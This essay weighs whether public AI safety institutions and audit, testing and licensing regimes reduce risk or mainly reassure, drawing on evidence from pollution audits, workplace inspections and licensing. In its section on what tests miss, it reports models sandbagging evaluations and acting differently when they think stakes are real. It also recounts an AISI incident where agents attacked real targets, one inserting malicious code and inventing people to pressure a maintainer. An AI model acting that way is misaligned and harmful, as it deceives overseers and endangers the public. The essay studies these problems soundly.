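# Do public AI safety institutions reduce risk or mainly reassure?

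## What AI safety institutions are and the two kinds of value they can have

A public AI safety institution is a government body, or a set of legal duties, meant to limit the harm artificial intelligence can do. Most date from 2023 or later, after ChatGPT made AI a political issue. They usually focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Only a few companies build these models, and even they cannot fully predict what a new one will be able to do.

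A public AI safety institution can lower the chance of a disaster. It can also reassure people, because someone in authority appears to be dealing with the risk. These effects often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

### Testing, auditing and licensing

It is more useful to sort public AI safety institutions by what the law lets each of them do than by name, because institutes, centres, agencies and registers overlap a good deal.

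A safety institute advises policymakers on AI risks and runs pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is a research organisation inside government that does both, testing leading models. It cannot block a model's release, and neither can its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to heed CAISI's findings. Good test results also don't prove that a model is safe. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, says in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that the science of evaluation is too weak to rule out every risk. Institutes produce information,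 and the good they do depends on who acts on it.

An audit regime requires a developer to let an outsider check its conduct against a written standard. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report by researchers from more than two dozen organisations, people outside the leading companies have no reliable way to judge whether those companies' safety claims are accurate. The case for audits starts from this problem. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first such requirement in any American state. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the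 result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, while the public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The value of an audit depends heavily on the standard it applies. In Illinois each developer must write and publish its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, so a large part of the audit checks whether the company did what it promised. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, treats this feature as crucial. A company with a weak framework could comply with it fully. The audit is also annual, and developers don't have to wait for it before a release.

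A licensing regime forbids an activity until an authority permits it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the legal risks of licensing AI models in the United States, uses the approval of aircraft designs, medicines and nuclear plants as templates. Regimes can require permission at different stages. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, notes that a regime could require a single licence before a company begins to develop a frontier model, then impose conditions on the holder through training and deployment. In China, the provider of a public-facing generative AI service must complete a filing with the internet regulator before launch. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had done so, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a periodic notice of completed filings.

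Observers disagreed for some time about whether that filing really is a licence. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, contrasts the accounts of two scholars of Chinese AI policy. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many firms now merely register their security assessments. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators did not accept a registration until they were satisfied with the model, which made the process closer to licensing. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024 and concluded that Sheehan's account was more accurate for public-facing generative models. Companies had to give the authorities test accounts before launch, and could go through several rounds of retraining before the regulator was satisfied. One lawyer said that nobody really fails, because a company that does not pass adjusts its model and tries again.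 *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) also classes the Chinese system as pre-market approval.

A requirement is a licence if an authority can keep a product off the market by withholding its consent. China's filing requirement for large models is a licence in practice. Illinois will have a similar-sounding rule from January 2027, when no large developer may operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is not a licence, because the statement covers such things as the company's names, addresses and owners, and the agency that receives it does not assess the model. Britain's register of the algorithms that government departments use is weaker still. Pi and colleagues found that no regulator reviews the entries and that departments can use a tool even if its entry is missing.

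### Risk reduction value

Risk reduction value is the fall in expected harm that an institution causes, compared with its absence:

risk reduction value = expected harm without the institution − expected harm with it

Expected harm is the severity of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all the harms. In an invented example, a country without an institute faces a 2% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that would kill 1,000 people, so the expected harm is 20 deaths a year. If an institute's testers find weaknesses, developers fix them, and the chance falls to 1.5%, expected harm falls to 15 deaths a year. The institute's risk reduction value is then five fewer expected deaths a year. The value would be the same if the chance stayed at 2% but the institute gave hospitals enough warning to limit the deaths from an attack to 750.

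To judge how much harm an institution prevents, we would have to compare the harm that occurs with the harm that would have occurred without it, which nobody can observe. Comparing harm before and after its founding can mislead. AI models keep getting more capable, so harm could rise after an institute opens even if it would have risen much further without the institute. A year without an attack is also weak evidence that an institute works, because at a 2% annual risk, 98 years in 100 would pass without an attack even if nobody tried to prevent one.

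An institute's value in reducing risk also depends on what would have happened without it. The institute adds little if companies would have run much the same tests on their own. Its value can be negative, however competent its staff, if a legislature would otherwise have passed stronger rules.

An estimate of risk reduction has to specify the harm being reduced. The Illinois act defines the harm as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of a few listed things, such as helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The Chinese assessment requires providers to show, among other things, that their models uphold core socialist values and avoid discrimination, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A strict requirement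 aimed at one harm may do nothing to prevent another. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) raised a similar concern about AISI's change of name, arguing that attention to misuse alone would neglect systems that malfunction.

### Reassurance value

Perceived risk is how likely and how bad people believe a harm to be. When an institution lowers perceived risk, people worry less. Reassurance value is how much that relief is worth to them, which an economist might try to measure by asking what they would pay for it. The relief is a real benefit even if they are wrong to believe they are safer.

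Reassurance value can be negative too. An institute that does its job well may discover that a popular model's safeguards are easy to defeat. If it publishes the finding, developers may fix the fault, but newspaper readers may become more anxious.

Reassurance is warranted to the extent that the fall in perceived risk matches a real fall in risk, and any excess is unwarranted. In the invented country, suppose people correctly put the yearly chance of an attack at 2%, and the institute lowers the true chance to 1.5%. If people then believe the chance is 1.5%, all of the reassurance is warranted. If they believe it is 0.5%, their estimate has fallen by 1.5 percentage points, of which 0.5 points are warranted and 1 point is not.

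Because the definition compares changes, reassurance can be unwarranted even when it makes someone's belief more accurate. For example, a person who put the chance at 10% might lower it to 2% on hearing that a ministry has opened an AI office, though the office has so far done nothing. That person's belief would now be more accurate, but the reassurance would be unwarranted because the office had done nothing to justify it. A measure of how well informed the public is would produce a different result, but the question here is what the institution contributes.

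A symbolic policy is a measure whose main effect is to show that government is acting. Such a measure may also provide some real protection, and its supporters may or may not be sincere. Critics of algorithm registers use the harsher phrase "transparency theater", which Pi and colleagues explain as a show of openness that gives outsiders no real means of understanding a system or holding anyone to account. Symbolic policy and unwarranted reassurance tend to occur together, but a symbolic measure reassures nobody if people can see that it is mainly for show.

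### Four combinations

An institution may only reduce risk, only reassure people, do both, or do neither. A block of flats can provide an example of each outcome.

| | People feel safer | People feel no safer |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk falls** | A smoke alarm that works and that the tenants have tested | A fire-resistant wall that none of the tenants knows about |
| **Risk does not fall** | A smoke alarm with a dead battery that everyone assumes is working | A smoke alarm that everyone knows is broken |

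A working smoke alarm and one with a dead battery look the same from the hallway. Someone has to press the test button to tell them apart, and people who already feel safe have little reason to do it. A fire wall protects tenants without making them feel safer, so although it may save more lives than any alarm in the building, no tenant will protest if the landlord lets it decay. An alarm that everyone knows is broken neither protects nor reassures, but somebody may replace it, which is less likely when nobody has noticed that the battery is dead.

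Real institutions rarely fit neatly into one cell. A testing body might slightly reduce the risk of one kind of attack, have no effect on other dangers, and reassure the public about all of them.

### Effect, intention and public valuation

People who argue about whether an institution is "just for show" often mean different things by the phrase. One may mean that the institution changes nothing, another that its founders wanted publicity, and a third that voters like it only because it reassures them. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

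Establishing what an institution does requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. What its founders intended is a separate, historical question, which can be studied through speeches, founding documents and the memories of those involved. For the AI Security Institute (AISI), that record is mixed. AISI says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which promises information directly and protection only indirectly. The introduction to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) begins with growth, health and better public services. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the institute, told a technology conference that leading on AI "also means leading on AI safety", which reflects some industrial ambition. TIME reports that government insiders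 argued democracies needed the technical skill to examine advanced AI systems if they were to have any say in decisions about them. One founder can hold all of these aims, and different founders can weight them differently.

The founders' motives don't determine what the institute achieves. A minister who wants only publicity can still end up employing a researcher who finds a serious flaw and persuades a company to fix it, and sincere founders can build an institute that nobody listens to. Cynics make the mistake of inferring motives from results, while founders tend to take their own good intentions as proof of good results.

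Why the public values an institution is a third question, well suited to surveys and experiments. People might support an AI institute because they believe it prevents harm or because its existence comforts them. Others may want a named official to blame when something goes wrong, which is neither risk reduction nor reassurance. Researchers could separate these motives by asking people whether they would still want the institute after learning that it had never changed an outcome. Those who wanted protection would withdraw their support, while those who wanted comfort might wish they hadn't been told.

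### Why political pressure enters into it

The central question is whether public AI safety institutions mainly reduce risk or mainly reassure, and how that reassurance affects demand for stronger rules. Political pressure is such demand when it comes from voters, campaigners and legislators and makes new rules more likely. The demand is usually for a binding measure, meaning a rule that developers must obey and that a public body can enforce, including by stopping a release.

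If people who feel safer stop asking for more, the institution has crowded out a stronger measure, because having a milder arrangement in place has weakened support for a binding rule. An institution could also make a binding rule more likely by keeping the subject in the news, training experts whom a future regulator would hire, or publishing findings that legislators cannot easily ignore. In January 2025, according to TIME, AISI was drawing up "capability thresholds", levels of dangerous ability that could trigger stricter regulation.

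The invented institute described earlier prevents five expected deaths a year through its laboratory work. A hypothetical licensing law would prevent ten more. If the institute's existence makes that law 60 percentage points less likely, this political effect adds six expected deaths a year, and the institute's overall risk reduction value is minus one. If its published findings make the law 20 points more likely, the overall value is plus seven with the same laboratory work.

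## How testing, auditing and licensing can lower AI risk

A test prevents harm only if four steps succeed in turn. The institution must get access to the model, the test must detect a real hazard, someone with power must act on the finding, and the action must prevent the harm.

### The four-link chain

The share of harm that an institution averts is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

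share averted = P(access) × P(detection) × P(action) × P(prevention)

Suppose an invented institute gets access to 90% of the models that matter. Its tests detect 60% of the hazards, somebody acts on half of the findings, and 70% of those actions work. The share of expected harm averted is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.189, or about 19%. If nobody could stop a release and developers fixed only what was cheap to fix, so that the chance of action fell to 0.1, the share averted would drop to about 4%, with the same staff running the same tests. In the invented country with 20 expected deaths a year, the institute would prevent nearly four of them in the first case and fewer than one in the second.

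Even if better science raised the second institute's detection rate from 60% to 90%, the institute would avert less than 6% of the harm.

The product can overstate how much an institute reduces risk. Hazards differ in severity, and if the worst are also the hardest to find, an institute can detect 60% of the hazards while those account for far less than 60% of the harm. Developers also test their own models, and if they would have fixed a third of the same hazards anyway, the institute deserves credit for about 13% rather than 19%. Any harm the testing causes must also be subtracted.

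### What an institute, an audit and a licence each change

A safety institute mainly improves detection. It can hire specialists a ministry would otherwise lack and draw on secret information that a company does not have. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the agency that houses the American centre, describes testing in classified settings. It adds that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model could do if its defences failed. But an institute without legal powers relies on the developer's goodwill to get access, and on the developer or a minister to act on its findings.

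An audit law such as the one in Illinois requires companies to give auditors access to documents. An auditor would catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run, but could easily miss a danger that the company's framework never mentions. An annual audit may also come too late to prevent some of the harm.

Licensing strengthens both access and action because a developer needs the authority's consent before release. The authority can refuse a licence if the developer denies it access or if it finds a serious hazard. If licensing raised access to 1 and action to 0.9 in the invented example, the share of harm averted would double to about 38%. But licensing does not improve detection. A licensing office whose tests caught only 10% of hazards would avert about 6% of the harm, hardly more than the institute that nobody obeys.

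### Deterrence and shared knowledge

Institutions can also lower risk without finding any flaws, because a developer that expects a competent inspection may fix them beforehand.

In another invented example, a developer knows of a flaw that would cost $2 million to fix. If testers find it and someone acts, the release is delayed and the developer loses $10 million. Using the first institute's numbers, the chance that testers get access, find the flaw and prompt action is 0.27, so leaving the flaw in place has an expected cost of $2.7 million, which is more than the cost of fixing it. If the chance that someone acts on a finding is only 0.1, the expected cost falls to $540,000 and the developer is better off taking the risk. Testing can therefore deter developers even without a particular finding, but only if they believe someone would act on one. For some companies, the threat of bad publicity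 might be enough.

Sharing knowledge depends less on power over developers. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including some in the United States, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). A developer can use it to find a flaw without any contact with AISI. Transformer reports that AISI also feeds its findings into British regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. A bank or hospital may therefore strengthen its defences even if the developer changes nothing. These benefits are real but hard to credit to one institution, because nobody records every user of a free tool.

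### Access and the 17 days

In 2023 Rishi Sunak got the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, to promise the British government access to their models. The details took longer to settle. According to TIME, the government asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, and the companies refused. Officials then found that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They still worried that companies might watch the tests and adjust their models to pass, so the companies agreed not to log the testing.

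The arrangement has produced a lot of testing. AISI had tested 16 models by January 2025. The annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026), puts the total at more than 30 and records access agreements with the major frontier developers. The American centre, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models not yet released. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* lists agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

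In September 2026, AISI's access to new models depended on developers' cooperation. Early that month, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model specialised in cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes the release as the first time the company had bypassed AISI. OpenAI let AISI test its Astra model that same week.

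On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". The request reportedly covered models that the two companies had launched on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) names them as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

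The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The two press reports were 17 days apart. AISI had lacked Mythos 5.1 for longer, since the beginning of September.

Seventeen days is short, but a missed pre-release test can't be made up later, because by then the public is using the model. An average access rate of 90% would also hide the fact that AISI lost access to two of the most important developers at the same time, at the US government's request, and that no British law prevented this. AISI's access therefore depends on that government's consent as well as the companies'.

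### What the tests find and what they miss

AISI's testers are good at breaking safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, records vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing DSIT's annual report, report that pre-deployment evaluations found dozens. Transformer notes that the developers' own technical documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

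This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because CAISI does some of its work in secret and the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments in June 2026. Money may explain part of the difference, since AISI has £66 million a year, while CAISI has about $15 million and less than a third of the staff.

Finding some flaws is much easier than showing that no serious ones remain. *Under the radar?*, a 2024 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew partly on interviews with specialists. It concluded that evaluations are useful but cannot show on their own that a model is safe. A model may behave differently in a real product than in a laboratory, developers may train on the test questions, deliberately or not, and outside testers often lack the access they need.

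Some of this has improved. Testers now get versions with the safeguards off, and instead of only asking questions they set AI agents to work through long tasks on simulated computer networks. Other problems have appeared or grown:

- The result depends on the budget. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute showed that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. A model can therefore look safe because the test was cheap. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes its warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".
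- A model may hold back. AISI tests for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms during an evaluation, but a model that did this well would be hard to catch.
- Testers may not know what the model believes about its situation. If it behaves badly only when it thinks the consequences are real, an obvious test will miss the problem, and if it misbehaves because it thinks everything is pretend, the test may exaggerate it.

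In July 2026, an accident at AISI showed that testing can itself create risk. Staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, with the internet connected and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided.

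The evaluation served its purpose by revealing persistent deception that nobody had asked for, but it also exposed members of the public to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. AISI lists badly configured tasks among the causes, along with monitoring that was not designed to watch the agents as they worked. AISI could not say when the agents understood that their targets were real.

AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause seems to have covered the week when AISI tested Astra, a model whose cybersecurity capability OpenAI classifies as "critical". If so, AISI tested Astra without those evaluations, but Astra would still have counted as a model tested.

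### Who acts on a finding

Kanishka Narayan, a junior British technology minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed "a large number" of vulnerabilities before release, after AISI found them. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces his answer, which gives no figure or list. AISI often keeps its results and the companies' responses private for security and intellectual property reasons. The developers' published lists are therefore better evidence than the minister's assurance, since a company has little reason to advertise flaws that did not exist. But outsiders cannot work out what fraction of AISI's findings led to a fix, so they cannot tell how much its testing lowers risk.

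Developers will probably also act voluntarily most often when it requires little sacrifice. Fixing a way around a safety filter may take days and protects the developer's reputation. Withholding a model found too dangerous to release would be a much larger sacrifice, and AISI has no power to require it.

The American government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a release, but its testers had little to do with the decision. Gold recounts in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that an export control order led Anthropic to pull Mythos and Fable. Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the American government had never before asked a company to restrict a launch in advance. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's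 model days before it went offline, and CAISI's head reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome, and attributes the order to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

Tests lower risk only if action depends on what they find. If officials are as likely to block a safe model as a dangerous one, the tests contribute nothing, however much power the government has. Testing and government power could become more closely linked. By November 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) said that its staff were informally reporting to a White House office. This might get a warning to a powerful person sooner, but it might also let that person influence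 what the testers look for. The centre has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so outsiders will struggle to tell which is happening.

### Legal powers in Britain, America and the European Union

| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access to models** | By agreement | By agreement | By law, for models on the European market |
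| **Power to order a fix** | None | None | Yes, through the European Commission |
| **Power over release** | None | None, though other parts of government have some | No approval before release, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| **Fines** | None | None | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The Act places its strictest requirements on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These requirements took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.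 Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Office can demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can require access to the source code. A developer that sells a model in Europe could not refuse an evaluation there on the grounds that the White House wanted to evaluate it first, though it could still avoid one by keeping the model out of Europe. Because no developer needs the Office's permission to launch, the Office is weaker than a licensing authority at stopping the launch of a dangerous model. It is strongest on access and on action after release. Its enforcement powers are only four months old, so it is too early to judge how firmly it will use them.

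Some American oversight is also mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the act will matter around the world. The act does not require a developer to let the state test a model or to get approval before releasing it.

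The federal government still relies mainly on voluntary agreement. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, promised a voluntary process for sharing models 30 days before release and ruled out licensing. The White House finalised a testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore can't check whether developers follow it.

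### Whether the action prevents harm

The last link, from fixing a flaw to preventing harm, has the least evidence. A fix prevents harm only if the attacker gives up, and an attacker who finds one route closed may look for another. AISI has broken every system it has tested, which implies that there is usually another route. A fix can still help by making the next attack slower and harder. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of malicious request, the newer one took 40 times as much expert effort to break. An amateur might well give up, though a hostile intelligence service might not.

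Attackers can also switch to a different model. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that the American review would cover only closed models, which developers keep under tight control. Anyone can download an open model and run it privately, and once people have copies, no regulator can recall them all. Stopping a closed model prevents little if an open one has the same dangerous ability, but if open models lag by several months, the delay may give defenders time to prepare.

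A rule that applies only at launch would also not prevent any harm that occurs before release. After its own accident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI warned that capable agents might cause damage while a developer or tester was using them internally.

### Counts of tests and fixes

Public AI safety institutions have tested more than 30 models, completed more than 40 evaluations and found dozens of vulnerabilities. These figures measure output, but they can't be used to work out how much harm was averted, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with the vulnerabilities or which ones developers would have caught anyway.

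What counts as one vulnerability isn't consistent either. In *Our 2025 year in review* (2025), Adam Beaumont, then AISI's director, reported some 62,000 vulnerabilities from a single exercise, while the institute's pre-deployment work has produced dozens. One serious flaw in a model's defences against helping with biological weapons could matter more than all 62,000. A rising count may mean that the testers have improved, the models have got worse, or the definition of a vulnerability has changed.

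DSIT lists AISI's work under an outcome called "technology you can trust". Its only measure of that outcome is the percentage of British adults who say they have recently encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That figure, which was 66% in the summer of 2025, would barely change if AISI prevented a catastrophe.

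## What audits, inspections and licences achieved where harm was measured

Nobody has yet measured how much harm an AI safety institution prevents. Researchers have measured this for some older kinds of oversight, where there are enough factories, injuries and car crashes to compare places that had an audit or inspection with similar places that did not. Their results range from a clear fall in harm to no detectable change.

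### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the strongest evidence on auditing comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 a court there ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The scheme had safeguards on paper: an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams had to requalify every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

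Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the state's two largest cities and left about half under the old rules. To check the accuracy of the old audits, they sent independent engineers unannounced to some of these plants to repeat the auditors' measurements.

The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The auditors seem to have recorded numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

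The price of an audit helps explain this. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. An auditor who took every reading would have made a loss on the job and probably lost the client.

At the other half of the plants, the researchers changed four things.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice of auditor** | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
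| **Payment** | The plant paid, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool paid, 45,000 rupees on average |
| **Checks on the auditor** | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeated 20% of readings (back-checks) |
| **Reward for accuracy** | None | From the second year, more accurate auditors earned more |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the reformed plants, so the improvement came from the new incentives rather than from hiring more honest people.

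About six months after the last audit visits, Duflo and colleagues found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk of punishment, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. The plants would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had never acted on honest reports.

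A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real. They also introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can tell which of them would have been enough alone. Pollution auditors measure a known substance with standard equipment. AI evaluators can't yet do that for many hazards, and even an honest evaluator can't get reliable results from a test that doesn't work.

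Still, the trial counts against any audit law that lets a company choose its own auditor. The Illinois act forbids a developer to tie the auditor's fee to the result, but the developer still hires the auditor. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed.

### Workplace inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency chooses some of its inspections at random, so researchers can measure their effects. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected single-site firms with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

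Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries than the comparison group and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The average injury therefore cost about a fifth less, so inspections may have been especially good at preventing serious injuries. I would not rely heavily on that inference, because a few very serious accidents can account for most of the costs.

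 The researchers found no sign that inspections drove firms out of business, or reduced their sales or employment.

The same researchers later studied a federal programme aimed at workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the programme, which was run as a large trial. The researchers' paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a fall of about 9%, and that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many by inspecting different workplaces.

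A safety inspector can see an unguarded machine, order the employer to fix it and impose a fine. Injuries are also common enough for researchers to detect a 9% fall. An AI institute that cut the chance of a catastrophe by 9% might be far more valuable, but catastrophes are too rare for researchers to detect that change with this kind of comparison.

### Car inspections and occupational licences

The economic case for inspecting cars is reasonable. Merrell points out in *The effectiveness of vehicle safety inspections* that good maintenance also protects other drivers, so owners left to themselves may do too little of it. New Jersey nevertheless ended its safety inspections in 2010, which let researchers test whether crashes increased.

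In *It's No Accident*, Hoagland and Woolley used data from 2000 to 2015 to compare the state with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before the change. They found no significant increase in the frequency or severity of accidents caused by car failure. *Vehicle Safety Inspections Don't Increase Safety* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cited this as a reason to scrap annual inspections.

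A newspaper analysis reported in Claims Journal's *No Rise in New Jersey Crashes Despite End of DMV Safety Inspections* (2014) found that vehicle malfunctions, the harm inspections target, accounted for only about 2% of crashes both before and after the state ended inspections. Drivers still had their own reasons to want working brakes, and the police could still ticket them for some defects. If ending inspections had increased malfunction crashes by a tenth, total crashes would have risen by only 0.2%, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation between years.

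The New Jersey evidence makes a large benefit unlikely but can't exclude a small one, which might still be worth paying for. The state saved about $12 million a year, close to the value that American regulators now put on preventing a single death, though drivers also saved time and repair costs. CITA's *The benefits of safety inspection in the US* presents a contrary American study, by Acharya and others, as evidence that inspections save lives. CITA represents the inspection industry and partly funded the study, which is a reason for caution but not for dismissing it.

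Occupational licensing, which forbids people to practise a trade without the state's permission, has a similarly weak record. A White House report, *Occupational Licensing* (2015), found that most studies detected no improvement in quality or safety, while prices tended to be higher. In a 2000 paper, for example, Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits and found that those from states with stricter dental licensing had no better teeth, although dentists there charged more.

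Anderson and colleagues, however, found in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020) that maternal deaths fell by several per cent when American states began to license midwives in the early twentieth century. This is compatible with the result of the dental study, which compared strict rules with less strict ones after every state had already excluded people with no training. The midwife study compared licensing with no licensing, at a time when skills varied greatly and mistakes could kill. Most of the benefit of licensing may come from excluding the least skilled people, with extra requirements adding little.

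For these licences, the authority also assesses a person once, at the start of a career. A licence for an AI model would be closer to drug approval, because the authority would examine the product.

### Power's argument about comfort

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, described in *The Audit Society* (1997) how an audit can comfort people without protecting them. Auditing had spread quickly in Britain during the 1980s and 1990s, from company accounts to areas such as hospitals and universities. Auditors can't examine everything a large organisation does, so they often check whether it has a system for controlling itself, with written procedures, signatures and records. Managers learn to produce the records. Auditors can then truthfully certify that the system exists, which reassures the public even though nobody has looked closely at the work itself. When a scandal follows,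 people usually demand more auditing.

Power relied mainly on institutional history and examples, so the studies of measured harm are a useful test of the argument.

Gujarat's old audits only partly fit this pattern. They produced many worthless reports, but the auditors were supposed to measure pollution directly, and many invented the results. The audits also gave little reassurance to the people closest to them. Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable, and industry asked the court to abolish them, arguing that the regulator ignored the reports. The scheme had still lasted 13 years when the trial began, so an empty audit can apparently survive without reassuring the people who run it. Whether the audits reassured people living downstream is unknown, because the trial did not measure that.

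The reformed audits and the California inspections show that checking can reduce harm when auditors or inspectors examine the hazard itself and a regulator can punish violations. But New Jersey's car inspectors also examined the hazard itself, with no detectable effect. Power's argument therefore explains one way oversight can fail. It can also fail because the problem is rare or because people would have fixed it anyway.

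Among AI measures, the argument applies best to audits like those in Illinois, which will check a developer against its own safety framework.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is an early example of compulsory AI audits. It covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. They must hire an independent auditor every year to check the tool for racial and sex bias. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

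For a tool that selects candidates, the main statistic is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

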